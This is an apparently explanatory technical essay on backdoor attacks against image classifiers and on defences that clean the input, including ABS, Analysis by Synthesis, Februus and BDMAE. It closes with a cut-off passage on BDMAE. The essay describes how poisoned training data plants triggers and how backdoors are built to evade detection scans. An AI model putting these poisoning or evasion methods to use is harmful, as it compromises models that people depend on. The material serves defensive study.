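# Backdoor defences that reconstruct the input, and why the trigger can survive

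## Backdoors, triggers and defences that act on the input

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model responds normally to ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular sign, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. For these networks, a trigger can be as small as one bright pixel. Researchers have proposed defences for every stage of a model's life. One family leaves the model unchanged and alters each input before the model processes it. In the more ambitious versions, a second, generative model redraws the picture to try to remove the trigger while keeping the content.

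### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. Suppose a company trains a network on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. An attacker with access to the collection takes 100 pictures of assorted digits, paints a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to 0, the target label. Training then adjusts the network to make as few errors as possible over all 10,000 pictures. The shape of the digit is the best guide to the label for 9,900 of them, but it is misleading for the other 100, and the only useful feature those share is the square. The network therefore learns to go by the shape unless there is a white square in the corner, in which case it answers 0.

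*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) poisoned a standard set of digits in this way. The trigger was a single bright pixel, and the attack was tried on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. The error on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and at least 99.91% of triggered pictures got the attacker's label. A buyer who tests such a network on clean pictures will therefore find nothing wrong with it. In a second experiment, on street signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

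An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training set. Adding about 50 poisoned pictures to a set of about 600,000 made a face-recognition network identify faces overlaid with a particular pair of sunglasses as the target person more than 90% of the time.

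### What a trigger can look like

The white square is a patch: it replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest untouched. A blended overlay does the reverse, changing every pixel slightly. If x is the clean picture and k a second picture, the triggered version is

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly k shows through. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise for k. The attacker can also use two different strengths. A low α in the training data helps the poisoned pictures slip past human reviewers, and a higher α later, when the attacker uses the backdoor, makes it fire more reliably.

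Unlike patches and overlays, which add something foreign to the picture, a warp only moves what is already there. In *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the attacker draws random displacements for a coarse grid of points, four by four in the experiments, and interpolates them smoothly across the image. Each pixel of the new picture then takes its value from a point slightly away from its own position. When Nguyen and Tran asked human judges to tell triggered pictures from genuine ones, the warp fooled them on 38.6% of triggered pictures, against 8.7% for the best of four earlier triggers. The networks at first learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training pictures with randomly altered warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor.

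Semantic triggers are features of the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that labels purple cars, or cars with a racing stripe, as birds. Nobody has to alter the digital file when the model is in use, so an innocent user with a purple car will also set off the backdoor. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the attacker uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people in training pictures. Semantic triggers are difficult for any defence designed to preserve an image's content, because the trigger is part of that content.

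All of these can be fixed triggers, which use the same pattern or feature for every input. An attacker can instead compute the trigger from the input, so that each picture gets its own change. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator network to do this, and trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for a different picture. The distinction is a little blurred, because a warp can use the same displacement field for every picture and still change different pixels by different amounts in each one.

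### Where a defence can act

Someone who controls the training data can search it for poisoned pictures. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that takes the network's internal activations for all training pictures with a given label and splits them into two clusters. If the clusters separate cleanly, one may contain the poisoned pictures, because the network uses different features to assign them that label.

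A defender who has only the finished model, but has access to its internals, can inspect or repair it. For each label, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign that label to any picture, and treats an abnormally small patch as evidence of a backdoor. Fine-Pruning (2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that they contain the backdoor.

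Finally, a defender can act on the input when the model is in use, through detection or purification. Detection decides whether an input carries a trigger and rejects it if so. STRIP, another method from 2019, overlays various other pictures on the input and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions for a clean picture should become erratic, while a strong trigger will keep producing the target label. Input purification changes every input before the suspect model receives it, so that a trigger loses its effect and the model can still answer. The purification is a reconstruction when a generative model produces all or part of the new input.

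Rejecting a suspicious picture is often enough. A door lock with face recognition, for example, can stay shut. But a car that detects a suspicious sticker on a road sign still has to identify the sign, which rejecting the picture doesn't do. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *SemPurify* that detection in general leaves the trigger in the picture, so the picture remains unusable for later steps.

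Purification matters most to people who have no other defence. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares three situations: using someone else's data, training platform or model. The attacker's power grows in that order and the defender's shrinks. A customer who reaches a model only through an online interface cannot retrain, prune or inspect it, but can process a picture before sending it, which is the only step the model's supplier cannot tamper with. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even an honest provider may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

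Studies differ in the limited access and data they assume the defender has, which makes their results harder to compare than they look. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in pictures, assumes a defender who can query the model but has no training data or examples of the trigger. The defender in *BDFirewall* can't send trial queries, because they cost money, but has a small set of clean pictures typical of the task. Yu and colleagues use no clean pictures from the task, relying instead on a separate image-tagging model that they trust to be free of the backdoor.

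### The task, stated formally

Write f for the suspect model, T for the function that adds the trigger, and P for the purifier. Let x be a clean picture, y its true label and t the target label. Before any defence, f(x) = y for most clean pictures and f(T(x)) = t for most triggered ones. The defender wants a P for which

f(P(T(x))) = y and f(P(x)) = y.

Both conditions are needed because the defender does not know which pictures carry a trigger, so has to run P on all of them. Either condition alone would be much easier to meet. For example, leaving every picture unchanged meets the second condition as well as the suspect model allows, but does nothing to meet the first.

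The conditions directly concern the label that f gives, not how the purified picture looks. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) describes ideal purification as recovering the clean picture exactly, P(T(x)) = x. This would be sufficient if the purifier also left clean pictures intact, but it isn't necessary, because a purified picture can differ from the original in many small ways and still get the right label. The worrying case is when a purified picture looks perfect to a person but the part of the trigger that remains, the residual trigger, still activates the backdoor in f. Whether it does depends on f, which the defender cannot inspect, and on T, which the attacker may have chosen with P in mind.

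This formulation fits semantic triggers less well. If the car in front of the camera really is purple, the attacker has not altered a clean x, so P has no original to recover.

### Three measures, and why one is not enough

Researchers evaluate a purifier by applying it to a test set of triggered and untriggered images and counting the labels the model gives the purified versions. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untriggered images that the model classifies correctly, and poison accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. A good purifier has low ASR and high CA and PA.

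ASR is usually the headline figure, but by itself it proves very little. In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target label is "bird". ASR and PA are measured on triggered versions of the 900 pictures that do not show birds. The purifier replaces every input with a plain grey square, which the suspect model labels "ship". No triggered picture is labelled "bird", so ASR is zero. However, the model is correct only on pictures that originally showed ships, which are 100 of the 1,000 clean pictures and 100 of the 900 triggered ones.

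| Purifier (invented figures) | ASR | CA | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Returns a grey square | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Spares clean pictures, mangles triggered ones | 2% | 90% | 45% |
| Works well | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The grey square has the best ASR in the table. The third row shows that ASR and CA can mislead even when used together, because only PA distinguishes it from the fourth row.

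Both cases have occurred in experiments. Miah and Bi tested ShrinkPad, an older defence that shrinks the picture and pads the border, on a traffic-sign classifier with a blended trigger. ASR fell from 99.7% to 0.7%, but CA also fell from 95.2% to 5.5%, roughly what the classifier would score by naming one common sign every time. Yu and colleagues compared ShrinkPad with their own method, SemPurify, which blurs the picture and then restores it with an image generator. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, again with a blended trigger, ShrinkPad had a lower ASR than SemPurify (0.6% against 1.2%) but also a much lower PA (37% against 83%).

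One result from the same experiments closely matches the third row. DataElixir, a purifier that first tries to detect triggered pictures, reached an ASR of 2.5% and a CA of 94.4% against a patch on traffic signs, but a PA of only 41.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute its high CA to the detection step, which leaves unflagged pictures unchanged. Presumably all the damage falls on the flagged pictures, so CA does not reflect it.

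Combining the measures into one score helps only if the score includes PA. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, uses two combined scores. The first takes the fall in ASR, subtracts the fall in CA, adds one and halves the result, so doing nothing scores 0.5. The invented grey square scores 0.575, slightly better than no defence. The second score replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in PA, which gives the grey square 0.13.

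Wu and colleagues also note that ASR and PA cannot add up to more than 100%, since no picture can receive both the target label and a different, true one. If they add up to less, the remainder is the share of triggered pictures that receive some other wrong label. The limit holds only if both rates leave out pictures that belong to the target class anyway, and in published tables the sum sometimes exceeds it. Yu and colleagues, for example, report an ASR of 100% and a PA of 10% on their ten-class set without a defence. Their PA probably includes pictures of the target class, which the backdoor labels correctly by accident, so the 10% does not mean that one triggered picture in ten escaped the backdoor.

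Comparing figures from different papers requires even more caution. Yu and colleagues measured a CA of 43%, and Miah and Bi measured 5.5%, for ShrinkPad against a blended trigger on the same collection of traffic signs. The two teams used different classifiers, and perhaps different settings for the shrinking and padding.

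## The two methods called ABS

Two unrelated methods are called ABS and are easy to confuse. In backdoor research, ABS normally means Artificial Brain Stimulation, which Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed in *ABS* as a way to scan a trained model for a backdoor. It reconstructs the trigger, not the clean input. In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to fool a model trained without a backdoor, ABS means Analysis by Synthesis, a classifier that Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) described in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. It regenerates the input, but there is no suspect model for it to protect. No backdoor defence that regenerates inputs seems to be called ABS.

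### Stimulating one neuron at a time

An image classifier passes a picture through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron outputs a number called its activation, and the last layer gives every label a score. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if one trigger works on every picture, training must have turned it into a strong feature of the target label, and that one neuron or a small group probably represents that feature. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for those neurons by setting neurons to unusual values and watching how the label scores change. The name ABS comes from electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique that uses an electric current to excite neurons in a living brain.

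The defender runs the model on a clean picture and records its activations. They then choose one neuron, hold the rest of its layer at the recorded values, and recompute the later layers for each of a range of values v of the chosen neuron. This gives a curve Zᵢ(v) of the score for each label i. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture, and the score for "car" is 0.1. At an activation of 70, the "car" score jumps to 1.2, which is enough to change the label. A neighbouring neuron produces no such jump.

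In the networks studied, these curves consist of straight segments, so they can be computed exactly. But the number of segments can grow as Nᵏ for k layers of N neurons, and the exact calculation took hours on a large model. The practical version samples the curve instead. It starts at the recorded activation, works outwards until the curves become straight, and adds points wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie on a line. A narrow peak could still fall between two samples, so the method staggers the sampling points for different labels. When one label's curve bends, the method takes extra samples, which can reveal a missed peak in another label's curve.

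One clean picture per label should be enough, because a trigger that works on any picture implies a peak that appears whichever picture the defender starts from. The same reasoning gives a way to rank the neurons. For neuron n and label i, the lift is

lift(n, i) = min over pictures [ max over v of Zᵢ(v) − Zᵢ(recorded activation) ]

where the minimum leaves out pictures that already belong to label i. A neuron ranks high if there is a large gap between its highest lift and its second highest. Neurons that stand for ordinary features tend to do badly on this measure. Some of them raise several labels at once, which makes the gap small, and others raise a label only on certain pictures, which makes the minimum small. The ten highest-ranked neurons become candidates.

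### From a candidate neuron to a trigger

A peak in the curve is weak evidence by itself, because the defender set the activation by hand and it may be one that no real picture could produce. In Liu and colleagues' example of a backdoored digit classifier, an ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar curves. No picture, clean or triggered, pushed the ordinary neuron above 1.8, where its curve was still flat, but a triggered picture pushed the compromised neuron to 10.4.

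For each candidate, the method therefore tries to construct a change to the picture that would produce the suspicious activation. It looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the picture x:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Gradient descent adjusts p and m step by step to make the following sum as small as possible:

w₁·(change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂·(activation of the candidate) + w₃·(size of m) − w₄·(similarity of x′ to x)

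The weights w₁ to w₄ set the balance, and a heavy penalty applies if the mask exceeds a size limit, which was 6% of the picture in most of the experiments. The term for the other neurons helps greatly to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature, because ordinary neurons respond to overlapping parts of a picture and it is hard to raise the activation of one without changing others. The activation of a neuron that training has tied to a trigger can rise with little effect on the rest.

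Some triggers have no fixed pattern to find. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers, one that makes pictures yellowish and one that turns them into high-contrast black and white. For these, the method fits a transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of its surroundings. Liu and colleagues left more complicated transformations to future work.

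The last step is to test the reconstructed trigger. The method builds it using 30% of the available clean pictures, stamps it on the rest, and measures the share of those that receive the target label. Liu and colleagues call this share REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger. ASR, by contrast, is measured with the attacker's original trigger.

Later papers often give the decision rule as a fixed threshold. *BELT* (2023), for instance, says that ABS reports a backdoor when REASR exceeds 88%. That number comes from the code that Liu and colleagues released, not from the 2019 paper, and Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) took it from there in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The 2019 paper's rule is to compute REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model and to suspect a backdoor if a candidate's score is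 an outlier among them.

The choice of rule affects which models are flagged. One backdoored model in the 2019 experiments detected road signs and had a picture of a bomb as its trigger. Its REASR was 77%, against 5% for a clean model on the same task, but with a threshold of 88% the backdoored model would pass as clean. Some clean models, meanwhile, reached 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The "triggers" that the method reconstructed from them looked like antlers and made the models classify other pictures as deer. Most deer in the collection have antlers, so the models had learned a real feature of deer that was strong enough to act like a backdoor.

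Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones, and REASR was at least 90% for nearly all the backdoored models. They also compared ABS with Neural Cleanse, which does not examine individual neurons. For patches and overlays on CIFAR-10, with one picture per label, they reported 98% to 100% for ABS and 7% to 27% for Neural Cleanse. With the whole training set, the figures for Neural Cleanse rose to between 60% and 73%. The two methods' figures are not quite comparable, because those for ABS are average REASR scores while those for Neural Cleanse are shares of models detected.

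Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 classifiers from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. For one age classifier, the reconstructed patch moved 88% of 1,000 test pictures into the 25–32 age group. For the other age classifiers, the figure was between 11% and 57%. They called the first classifier suspicious, or at least faulty, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

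### What a recovered trigger can do for cleaning inputs

A defender who has recovered the trigger can reject the model, or retrain it on correctly labelled pictures that carry the trigger. In connection with Neural Cleanse, *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) also describes filtering out inputs that contain the trigger and pruning the neurons that respond to it. The defender can also try to remove the trigger from each input before the model processes it. *REFINE* (2025) counts this as one of two main types of preprocessing defence and argues that both have intrinsic limitations.

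One difficulty is visible in the equation for x′. Where the mask equals 1, the triggered picture contains only the pattern, and the original pixels are gone. Knowing the pattern perfectly does not bring them back, so the defender has to fill the hole with something plausible. A blended overlay is more forgiving. If the defender knows both the overlaid picture k and its strength α, then

x = (T(x) − αk) / (1 − α)

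recovers the clean picture apart from rounding errors. The black-and-white photo filter is more like the patch in this respect, since no formula can restore the colours it discarded.

A larger problem is that the scan can find a trigger that works but isn't the one the attacker uses. Some of the patches that Liu and colleagues reconstructed looked like the real trigger but appeared in a different part of the picture. Those models reacted to the trigger anywhere in the picture, so its reconstructed position depended only on where the optimisation started. A defender who used the reconstructed mask to choose which pixels to repaint would repaint the wrong region and leave the real trigger in place. False alarms would also cause damage, such as removing the antlers from deer in the CIFAR-10 example.

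The scan also requires access to the model's neurons, so a customer who reaches the model only through an online service cannot use it. *DeBackdoor* (2025) presents a newer scan that needs only the model's outputs. In its experiments, this scan outperformed ABS and several other established defences in most settings, even though ABS used access to the model's neurons.

### Where the scan fails

Liu and colleagues acknowledged assuming that each target label has one trigger, that the trigger works on pictures of any class, and that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal it. When they tried triggers that each worked on only one class, the scan found nine out of ten but also gave a clean model a REASR of 100% for "deer". They also trained models to spread the backdoor over many neurons, and still detected all of them by examining 40 candidates instead of ten.

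Other researchers soon got around the single-neuron assumption. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that the scan misses a backdoor that responds only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. But Liu and colleagues had explicitly excluded combinations of triggers, so this attack shows the method's narrow scope more than a failure within it.

Qiu and colleagues' results are more damaging, because their main experiment kept to the conditions for which Liu and colleagues designed the scan. The trigger was one small white shape that covered 3.5% of the picture and worked on every class. Qiu and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, varying only the share of training pictures that carried the trigger. ASR was above 99% for the backdoored models. But when 11% or 1.5% of the training pictures were poisoned,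 REASR stayed below 0.88 and was about the same as for clean models.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that poisoning half of the training set changes a few neurons drastically, whereas a lower rate leaves the backdoor behaviour spread across the network. Half is far more than the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues needed, which was less than 0.01%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, in which Liu and colleagues poisoned 1%, 9% and 50% of the training data and reported REASR scores close to 100%. Qiu and colleagues point out that the earlier paper gives one score for all three rates, and that they could match it only in their best case. The two teams also used different networks, and in the later tests REASR depended heavily on the network. So the poisoning rate at which the scan stops working is unclear, and it probably varies between models.

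In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues designed a backdoor to violate the single-neuron assumption. They further trained a clean model on data that was half poisoned, a rate chosen so that the scan would normally succeed. They kept every weight within 0.01 of its original value, which forced the backdoor to rely on tiny changes to many neurons.

| Pictures and network | ASR | Highest REASR, clean model | Highest REASR, backdoored model |
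|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 99.8% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 99.8% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 99.9% | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Lowering the threshold would not help here. In two of the four rows the clean model has the higher score.

Newer attacks have also evaded the scan. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) plants backdoors through distilled datasets, in which a few synthetic pictures replace a large training set. ABS found no compromised neurons in any of the resulting models. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, May 2026) reported a similar result for visual prompt learning. In this method, a customer leaves the weights of a large pretrained network unchanged and learns a border of pixels, called the prompt, that makes the network perform a new task when added to each picture.

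In this scenario, the attacker supplies the network. They alternate between learning a prompt, as the customer will later do, and training the network to give the target label when it receives both a prompt and a small white patch. In one test on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 98.7%. On the network's original task, with no prompt, the patch's ASR was 0.10%, the same as for a clean network.

Yang and colleagues ran ABS on six backdoored models, using 50 clean pictures that Liu and colleagues had supplied for the purpose. ABS flagged none of the models. Three of these misses are unsurprising because the backdoors were untargeted. The patch moved each picture to the next class in the list, so there was no single target label for a neuron to raise the score of. The other three models each had one patch and one target label, which is the kind of backdoor ABS is supposed to find.

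Yang and colleagues say most of the defences they tested failed because the backdoor stays dormant unless the prompt and the trigger are both present. That can't be the whole explanation for ABS, because they scanned the models with the prompt attached. A backdoor spread over many neurons, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, would also explain the result, but this is a guess. Yang and colleagues report only the verdicts for ABS, so readers can't tell how close the scores came to the threshold.

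### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott and colleagues were working on a different problem, adversarial examples for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Several earlier defences had used a generative model to redraw each picture as a natural-looking one, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. They objected that this left the classifier as easy to fool as before, because an attacker only had to find an input whose redrawn version would fool it. They therefore removed the classifier and used generative models to assign the label.

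The method uses ten variational autoencoders, each trained on pictures of one digit. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder draws a picture from that code. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that typical codes give typical pictures. The autoencoder for sevens learns to draw sevens with different slants and thicknesses, but is never trained to draw a three.

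To classify a new picture, the method measures how well each of the ten decoders can reproduce it. The encoder could supply a code immediately, but it is itself a neural network that small changes can mislead, so the method doesn't use it at this stage. Instead, for each digit it tries 8,000 random codes, takes the best, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for digit y is

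ℓ_y(x) = max over z [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − D(z) ] + C

where G_y(z) is the picture that decoder y draws from code z, σ sets how much mismatch to tolerate, and C is a constant. D(z) is a penalty for unusual codes, without which a decoder might match a strange picture by using an extreme code. A clearly written seven gets a high score from the decoder for sevens. The decoder for threes has to accept either a poor match or an unlikely code.

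The score approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y), the log-probability of the picture x given the digit y. Bayes' rule connects this to the probability that the method needs for classification:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y)·p(y)

With roughly equal numbers of each digit, the model predicts the digit with the highest score. Schott and colleagues also add a small constant to each exponentiated score before converting the scores into probabilities. If no decoder can reconstruct the input well, as with random noise, the ten digits then get about equal probabilities, whereas an ordinary network can label noise as a digit with high confidence.

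A useful property of the formula is that a small change to the picture can only change the scores by a limited amount. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of length ε to a picture of digit y, and let r be the distance ‖G_y(z) − x‖ for the code z that was best before the change. If the method keeps the same z, expanding the square shows that the score for y falls by at most

εr/σ² + ε²/(2σ²)

Searching for a better code can only reduce the loss. A similar argument limits how far the scores for other digits can rise, and combining the two arguments gives a distance within which the label cannot change. This distance averaged 0.69 for the test pictures, provided that the search finds the best codes.

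Schott and colleagues then attacked the method under three different limits on changes to the picture. With brightness running from 0 to 1, L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary network and one trained on data that included attacked pictures, which is called adversarial training. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly against the best of all the attacks tried.

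| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Analysis by Synthesis | Binary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L2 up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| L∞ up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| L0 up to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training did best against the type of change used in that training, and failed completely when the attacker could alter 12 pixels freely. Analysis by Synthesis withstood the 12-pixel attack but not small changes to every pixel, probably because it relies on squared distance. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and changing each by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, far above the 1.5 in the L2 row. The binary version first rounds every pixel to black or white, which removes most changes of this kind. Rounding loses little of the image because the digits are already almost purely black and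 white.

These figures may be too favourable, since a better attack could lower them. The strongest attacks usually follow the model's gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the structure of their method makes these impossible to calculate exactly. They therefore estimated the gradients numerically, and also devised an attack that gradually moves the picture towards the best drawing of another digit. The method did not extend easily to harder pictures. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary networks of Liu and colleagues scored around 90%.

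### Why it is not a purifier

A purifier prepares inputs for a suspect model f, whereas Analysis by Synthesis replaces f. It also produces reconstructed images, but it takes the label from their scores and never passes them to another model. A backdoor in a purchased classifier could not affect the result, because the defender would no longer use that classifier.

To use this method against a backdoor, the defender needs enough clean, labelled pictures of every class to train a generative model for each one. With that much data, the defender could probably train an ordinary classifier too. The pictures have to be clean because an autoencoder trained on poisoned ones may learn to reproduce the trigger. The MNIST experiments tested only adversarial examples, so they don't show how well the method would resist a backdoor attack on its own training data.

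Choosing the best of the ten drawings already amounts to choosing a digit. Sending that drawing to the suspect model would be an easy way to turn the method into a purifier, but the model could only give the same digit or a wrong one.

A practical purifier has to leave the classification to f, so the objection that Schott and colleagues raised against the earlier defences applies again. In one way the objection is stronger for backdoors, because the attacker has built a weakness into f and does not have to search for one. But the attacker must choose the trigger when planting the backdoor, possibly long before the defender chooses a purifier, and redrawing the input may remove a trigger that was not designed to survive it.

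## Finding the trigger and repainting that region

A purifier doesn't have to redraw the whole picture. If the trigger is a sticker in one corner, the defender can cut out that corner, let a generative model fill the gap, and pass on the rest unchanged. Such a purifier first estimates a mask m̂, which is 1 where it places the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and then computes

P(x′) = (1 − m̂)·x′ + m̂·G(x′, m̂)

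where x′ is the received picture and G(x′, m̂) is what the generative model paints from the part of x′ outside the mask.

The defence replaces every received pixel where m̂ is 1, which removes any trigger that lies wholly inside the mask. It copies pixels exactly where m̂ is 0, which preserves the content of clean pictures but also any part of the trigger that the mask misses.

### Februus

In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) tried to locate a backdoor trigger by measuring how much each part of a picture influences the prediction. A trigger that can override everything else in the picture must have an unusually large influence, so this measurement should reveal where it is.

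Februus uses a tool called GradCAM. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of small grids, and each grid aᵢ records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position. If y is the score of the predicted label, GradCAM computes

αᵢ = average over positions of ∂y/∂aᵢ

heat map = max(0, Σ αᵢaᵢ)

The weight αᵢ measures how much the score would rise if feature i were stronger. The heat map is therefore high where the picture contains features that favour the predicted label. Februus scales the map to run from 0 to 1 and covers the region above a threshold with grey. The defender sets the threshold once for each task, to remove as much of the picture as possible while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out clean pictures. The thresholds in the experiments were between 0.5 and 0.8.

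The grey box alone can reduce the classifier's accuracy by up to 10%, so Februus fills it in with a generative adversarial network. The network's generator paints the missing region. Its discriminators learn to tell painted pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to paint pictures that they classify as real. Februus has one discriminator for the whole picture and another for the filled region. Doan and colleagues trained the network on unlabelled pictures with grey boxes of random sizes in random places, and also penalised the generator for differences from the real pixels underneath. The whole process took between 6 and 30 milliseconds per picture on a desktop graphics card.

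| Pictures | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after | PA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flower | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| German traffic signs | Post-it note | 100% | 0.00% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| Belgian traffic signs | Flower | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| Faces | Flag badge or tattoo | 100% | 0.00% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

On both sets of traffic signs, PA is higher than CA, so the classifier did better on pictures that had carried a trigger. This is probably because every heat map is scaled to reach 1 somewhere, so Februus always removes something. On a triggered picture it removes the sticker, but on a clean one it removes whatever most supports the correct answer, which for a deer may be the antlers.

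Doan and colleagues also tried harder triggers, mostly on the face-recognition task. After Februus, the ASR was 0.01% for two different flag badges with the same target label and 0.04% for different triggers with different target labels. If each picture carries only one of the triggers, these tests are easier than they sound, because Februus still has just one object to find. A trigger made of separate pieces is a better test of the mask, and its ASR was 0.32%. For triggers that moved to a new position, Doan and colleagues showed examples of successful removal but gave no separate success rate.

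Februus was less effective against source-specific triggers. Doan and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to the trigger only on the faces of 50 of the 170 people. Februus reduced the ASR from 98.0% to 15.2%, with a PA of 83.6%. Removing larger regions would have lowered the ASR further, but it would also have reduced accuracy. These triggers were plausibly harder to remove because the prediction now depended on the face as well as the trigger, so the heat map was spread over both.

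The researchers also tested Februus against an attacker who knows about GradCAM and trains the suspect model with a penalty meant to keep the heat map low on triggered pictures. A weak penalty made little difference. A strong one damaged the backdoor and the model's ordinary accuracy, and average confidence dropped below 20%, which could alert a defender. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few ways of training such a model, all devised by Februus's own designers.

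### How sensitive Februus is to its settings

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, retested Februus on other networks and with much smaller triggers. They replaced GradCAM with two newer variants because the original worked poorly on their deeper networks. With one variant, the ASR on CIFAR-10 after the defence was 2.7% for the shallow network that Doan and colleagues had used and 11.0% for a deeper one.

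The threshold mattered even more. The next table shows the other variant's results for a white two-by-two-pixel trigger on German traffic signs.

| Threshold | ASR | CA | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5% | 98.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 77.3% | 83.6% | 22.4% |
| 0.7 | 18.4% | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 45.0% | 91.5% |

No row is usable, because at 0.8 the mask often misses four pixels in a corner, and at 0.6 it removes so much of a clean sign that the classifier is wrong more than half the time. The PA of 91.5% in the last row again suggests that the heat map highlights the trigger when there is one and the sign when there isn't.

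Februus also needs the gradients of the suspect model, which an online service doesn't provide.

### BDMAE

Sun and colleagues' method, BDMAE, also works through an online service. It needs only the label that the model returns for each picture, and no clean pictures from the task. Its generative model is a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct pictures with most of their content missing. Sun and colleagues used a publicly available one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of tiles and can usually recover the content when 75% of the tiles are hidden.

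BDMAE first hides 147 of the 196 tiles at random, fills them in with the autoencoder, and runs the suspect model on the result to get a label. It does this 25 times, in five rounds of five, and gives each tile two scores.

The image score measures how badly the autoencoder predicts a tile. In each round, BDMAE assembles an image entirely from reconstructed tiles and compares it with the received image using a standard measure of structural similarity. A sticker is mostly unrelated to its surroundings, so the reconstruction is unlikely to contain it and the similarity there should be low.

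The label score is the share of the 25 trials in which the tile was hidden and the label changed. If the trigger fits in one tile and hiding it always restores the correct label, that tile scores about 0.75, because it is hidden in about 75% of trials and the label changes in all of those. Any other tile scores about 0.56, because it is also hidden in about 75% of the trials where the label changes. With only 25 trials, random variation can easily obscure this small gap.

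A refinement step widens the gap in scores between trigger tiles and clean ones. BDMAE takes the most suspicious tiles and hides half of them, choosing those with high scores and favouring neighbours of tiles already chosen, since most triggers are continuous shapes. If the predicted label changes, BDMAE raises the hidden tiles' scores by 0.05 and lowers the other half's by 0.05. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse. It repeats this ten times for each of its two sets of scores, then averages the two sets.

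Finally, it repaints the tiles that exceed a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. Because no single threshold suited every attack, Sun and colleagues used five, from 0.6 down to 0.4, and blended the results. If more than a quarter of the tiles exceed the lowest threshold, the method raises all five until at most a quarter exceed the lowest.

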